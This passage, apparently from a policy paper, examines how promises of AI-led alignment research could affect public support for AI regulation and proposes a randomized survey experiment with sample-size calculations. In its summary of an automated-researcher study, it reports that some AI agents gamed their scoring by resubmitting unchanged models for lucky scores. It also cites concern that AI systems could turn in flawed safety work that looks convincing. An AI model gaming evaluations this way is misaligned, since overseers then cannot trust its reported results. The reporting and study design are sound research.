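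Anthropic is at least as cautious. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) lists how alignment would be solved in a world of self-improving AI among the things the company is least certain about. The systems might discover solutions that people have missed, or the rare faults in today's models might become more frequent as each model builds the next, until people lose control.

### What automated researchers have achieved

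*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides the best evidence that the promise has some substance. In the study, AI agents worked on ten known faults in small, openly available AI models, including flattering users, stating falsehoods under pressure and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, scored the result on three to five public tests and shared what they learned.

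The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. 28 experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

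A news report could make the same result sound dramatic or modest, depending on which comparison it used. For stating falsehoods, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the human proposals closed 20 percent. It also reports that the agents' best method was 20 percent better than the best human one.

The agents could only work on faults that somebody already knew how to measure. There is no test for a new or very rare fault, and a fault that appears only after days of work would take far longer to study. Some agents also cheated. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a lucky score, though none of these became a reported result. Chen and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research may be practical soon, which is much narrower than claiming that AI will solve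 alignment.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that where safety research has no clear test, AI systems could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then sincerely announce a success that hadn't happened. Such an announcement is more dangerous than an ordinary exaggeration, because even an honest and well-informed speaker could be wrong.

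### How the promise compares with the fixes in the experiments

At present, developers mostly offer automated alignment alongside precaution. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) wants to focus automated research on alignment and slow development when necessary. He writes that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also wants compulsory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

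Other leaders have made similar statements. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed a July 2026 letter asking the US government to help create ways to pace AI development. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, with proof of safeguards before each increase. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they didn't say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance. These messages resemble the balanced texts on geoengineering, which also called for emission cuts.

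But precaution can delay AI-led alignment research, unlike the other fixes. A carbon tax doesn't stop anyone from building machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and social distancing didn't delay the vaccines. OpenAI expects the same kind of system to do both general AI research and alignment research, so slowing general AI research could also delay alignment research.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that releasing a much stronger AI system now carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, and that two more years of human research would reduce the risk to 4 percent. Waiting then lowers the risk by

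5 − 4 = 1 percentage point.

If automated research would bring the later risk down to 1 percent, waiting lowers it by

5 − 1 = 4 percentage points.

As with the vaccines, a fix that will arrive soon gives people more reason to be careful until then. But if the automated research depends on the stronger system, so that waiting prevents the research, the later risk stays at 4 percent and the extra reason to wait disappears. Someone who believes this could oppose a slowdown without being complacent about the danger.

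Pachocki sees the need for defences against dangerous AI as the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular, because the proposed defence against powerful AI is more powerful AI. Pachocki's argument counts against a slowdown, but much less against compulsory testing or outside audits. A promise that AI will align AI could therefore reduce support for a slowdown while leaving support for other rules unchanged.

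The promise also sounds less certain than the vaccine news did. Swedes read about vaccines that had passed their trials and would probably win approval within weeks. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is more than a year away, and reaching it wouldn't mean that alignment was solved. Alignment also has no accepted equivalent of a vaccine trial to show the public that a method works on systems smarter than people, so most listeners would have to rely on whoever makes the announcement.

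The promise that AI will align AI will often come from a company with AI to sell. Few Americans in the Verasight poll thought that AI companies designed their regulatory proposals mainly to protect the public. Still, an executive who has spent years warning about AI might be unusually convincing when he says the danger has passed, because his warnings seemed to go against his interests. Political party could also matter, as it did for messages about geoengineering. If a president presents the companies' promise, his supporters may trust it more and his opponents less.

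American companies already have something close to an industry-wide pledge. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). They promised internal risk reviews, outside audits and board oversight. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to give Americans and customers confidence that the technology works as intended (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

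The accord promises procedures rather than a technical solution, and it covers only American companies. But it offers voluntary versions of measures that a law might require, much like the company programmes that reduced demand for environmental regulation. Headlines can also omit the word "voluntary", as IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) does.

Automated alignment may frighten people who already worry about losing control of AI, rather than reassure them. Others may find it no stranger than antivirus software checking for harmful programs. The reaction depends largely on whether people imagine a tool that humans direct or a machine that has taken over their job.

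### Who would pay for precaution

People who vote for a carbon tax expect to pay it, whereas rules on AI development fall first on companies. People who expect to pay nothing have less to gain from believing that a rule is unnecessary, so they may be less eager to believe a promise that AI will align AI.

The experiments give this argument only weak support. Voluntary company programmes reduced Americans' demand for environmental rules even though those rules also burdened companies first. In the nudge experiments, describing the carbon tax as painful did not clearly make support for it fall further, as it should have if people mainly wanted to avoid a personal cost.

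People may also expect AI rules to leave them worse off eventually. A slowdown could make AI services more expensive or delay new medicines. It could also hurt people's savings, since roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to AI by July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A campaign against regulation would have good reason to point out these risks.

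### Predictions for four kinds of message

Researchers have not tested how promises that AI will align AI affect support for AI rules, so these predictions are inferences from experiments on other topics. They concern average support in the short run.

An account that describes automated alignment as promising but unproven, and explains that rules are still necessary, should change support for rules very little. In the 2024 experiment, a comparable text on solar geoengineering had little or no effect on support for emission cuts. The result could differ for AI because Americans have argued about climate policy for decades, while many don't yet have firm opinions about AI safety. Newer opinions may be easier to change in either direction.

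Support for precaution could fall if a trusted source claimed that the problem of aligning AI was nearly solved. Calling geoengineering a major solution reduced support for emission cuts, and news of effective vaccines made Swedes plan to be less careful. But the effect could be small. In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, good news about AI and the environment lowered support for rules on AI companies only slightly, if at all.

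The main reason to doubt this prediction is that people may not believe that AI will align AI. Participants in the dial tests rejected many optimistic promises about AI, and Democrats had less trust in speakers who presented geoengineering as a substitute for emission cuts. Even people who believed the claim might want rules for other reasons.

A pledge by the whole industry could lower support further. In the American experiments on company programmes, demand for regulation fell most when every company in an industry took part. People may see no need for a law requiring a technical solution if every company has already agreed to use it. But AI companies may fail to convince people that their measures work, as the companies in the Swiss experiment failed to. The prediction that a pledge would have a larger effect than a strong technical promise is especially uncertain, because no experiment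 has compared the two.

Telling people that AI will supervise AI could make them more worried. Even a balanced description of solar geoengineering made people less confident that technology would solve global warming.

However, more worry might not increase support for rules. That description did not detectably change policy preferences, and describing geoengineering as a disaster reduced support for emission cuts.

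### An experiment on promises about alignment

To test these predictions, researchers could give everyone the same short explanation of the alignment problem and of several proposed rules. Chance would then decide which of four equally long texts each person reads:

- The control text gives neutral facts about how companies train AI, with no mention of a solution.
- The balanced promise explains that AI systems may help solve alignment, but that nobody knows yet whether this will work and rules are still needed.
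- The strong promise announces that AI systems have nearly solved alignment.
- The industry-wide pledge repeats the strong promise and adds that every major AI company has agreed to use the solution.

The pledge text contains the strong promise, so comparing it with the strong promise alone would show what universal participation adds. The researchers would also randomly attribute every text, including the control, to either an AI company executive or an independent university scientist, which makes eight groups. If the control text had no speaker, the researchers could not separate the effect of a promise from the effect of hearing from an executive.

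Everyone in the main experiment learns about the alignment problem before reading a promise, but in real life people may first hear of the problem from the promise. A ninth group could read about an unrelated subject and then answer the same policy questions, which would show how much of any change in support comes from learning that the problem exists.

The survey should ask separately about slowing AI development, compulsory safety tests, outside audits and legal liability for harm. A random half of the participants could read that companies would pay for these rules, and the other half that they themselves would pay $10 more a month for AI services. If personal cost makes reassurance more attractive, the strong promise should lower support more among participants told they would pay.

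Participants should also make a decision with real money. The researchers could give each person a dollar to split however they liked between keeping it, donating to a group campaigning for AI safety rules, and donating to automated alignment research. If the promise increased donations to the research but didn't change donations to the campaign, it would have attracted support for the fix without reducing support for rules.

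Researchers should ask about politics, trust in AI companies and worry about AI at least a week before participants do the reading, so that the questions don't remind them of the danger just beforehand. A follow-up survey a month later would show whether any effect lasts. The researchers would have to tell participants at the end that the strong promise and the pledge are false.

### How many people it would need

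For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* SD between two texts at the usual significance level, each text needs about

*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / *d*)²

readers. With *d* = 0.1, this comes to

2 × (2.8 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,570 people.

Halving the effect to 0.05 SD quadruples the number to about 6,280. The table applies the same method to the main questions. The totals cover all four texts but not the ninth group.

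| What researchers want to detect | People per text | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A promise changes support for rules by 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| A promise changes support for rules by 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 25,100 |
| The effect of a promise differs by 0.1 SD between speakers | 6,280 | 25,100 |
| The share who donate to the campaign falls from 15 to 13.5 percent | 8,500 | 34,000 |

Comparing the speakers takes four times as many people as detecting a simple effect of the same size, because it measures a difference between two differences. Comparing people who would and wouldn't pay for the rules takes as many, but it can use the same participants. The donation figures assume that 15 percent of people would give to the campaign, about the share who gave to the climate fund in Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's experiment. When most people give nothing, a loss of one donor in ten is hard to detect.

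Comparing three promises with the control also creates three chances of a false positive. A simple correction, dividing the 0.05 threshold by three, would require about a third more people.

Adjusting for answers to the earlier questions could save much of that expense. It would reduce the sample from 25,100 people to about 13,600 if those answers accounted for 46 percent of the variation in support, as similar ones did in the survey by Bullock and colleagues. They would probably account for somewhat less, because answers from the same questionnaire tend to agree more closely than answers given a week apart.

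With 6,280 people per text, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend only about 0.035 SD on either side of the estimate, even without that adjustment. An estimate near zero would be good evidence that reading the promise once barely changes average support for AI rules. The same experiment could include legislative staff and officials who work on technology policy, but there are too few of them for it to detect such small effects in that group.
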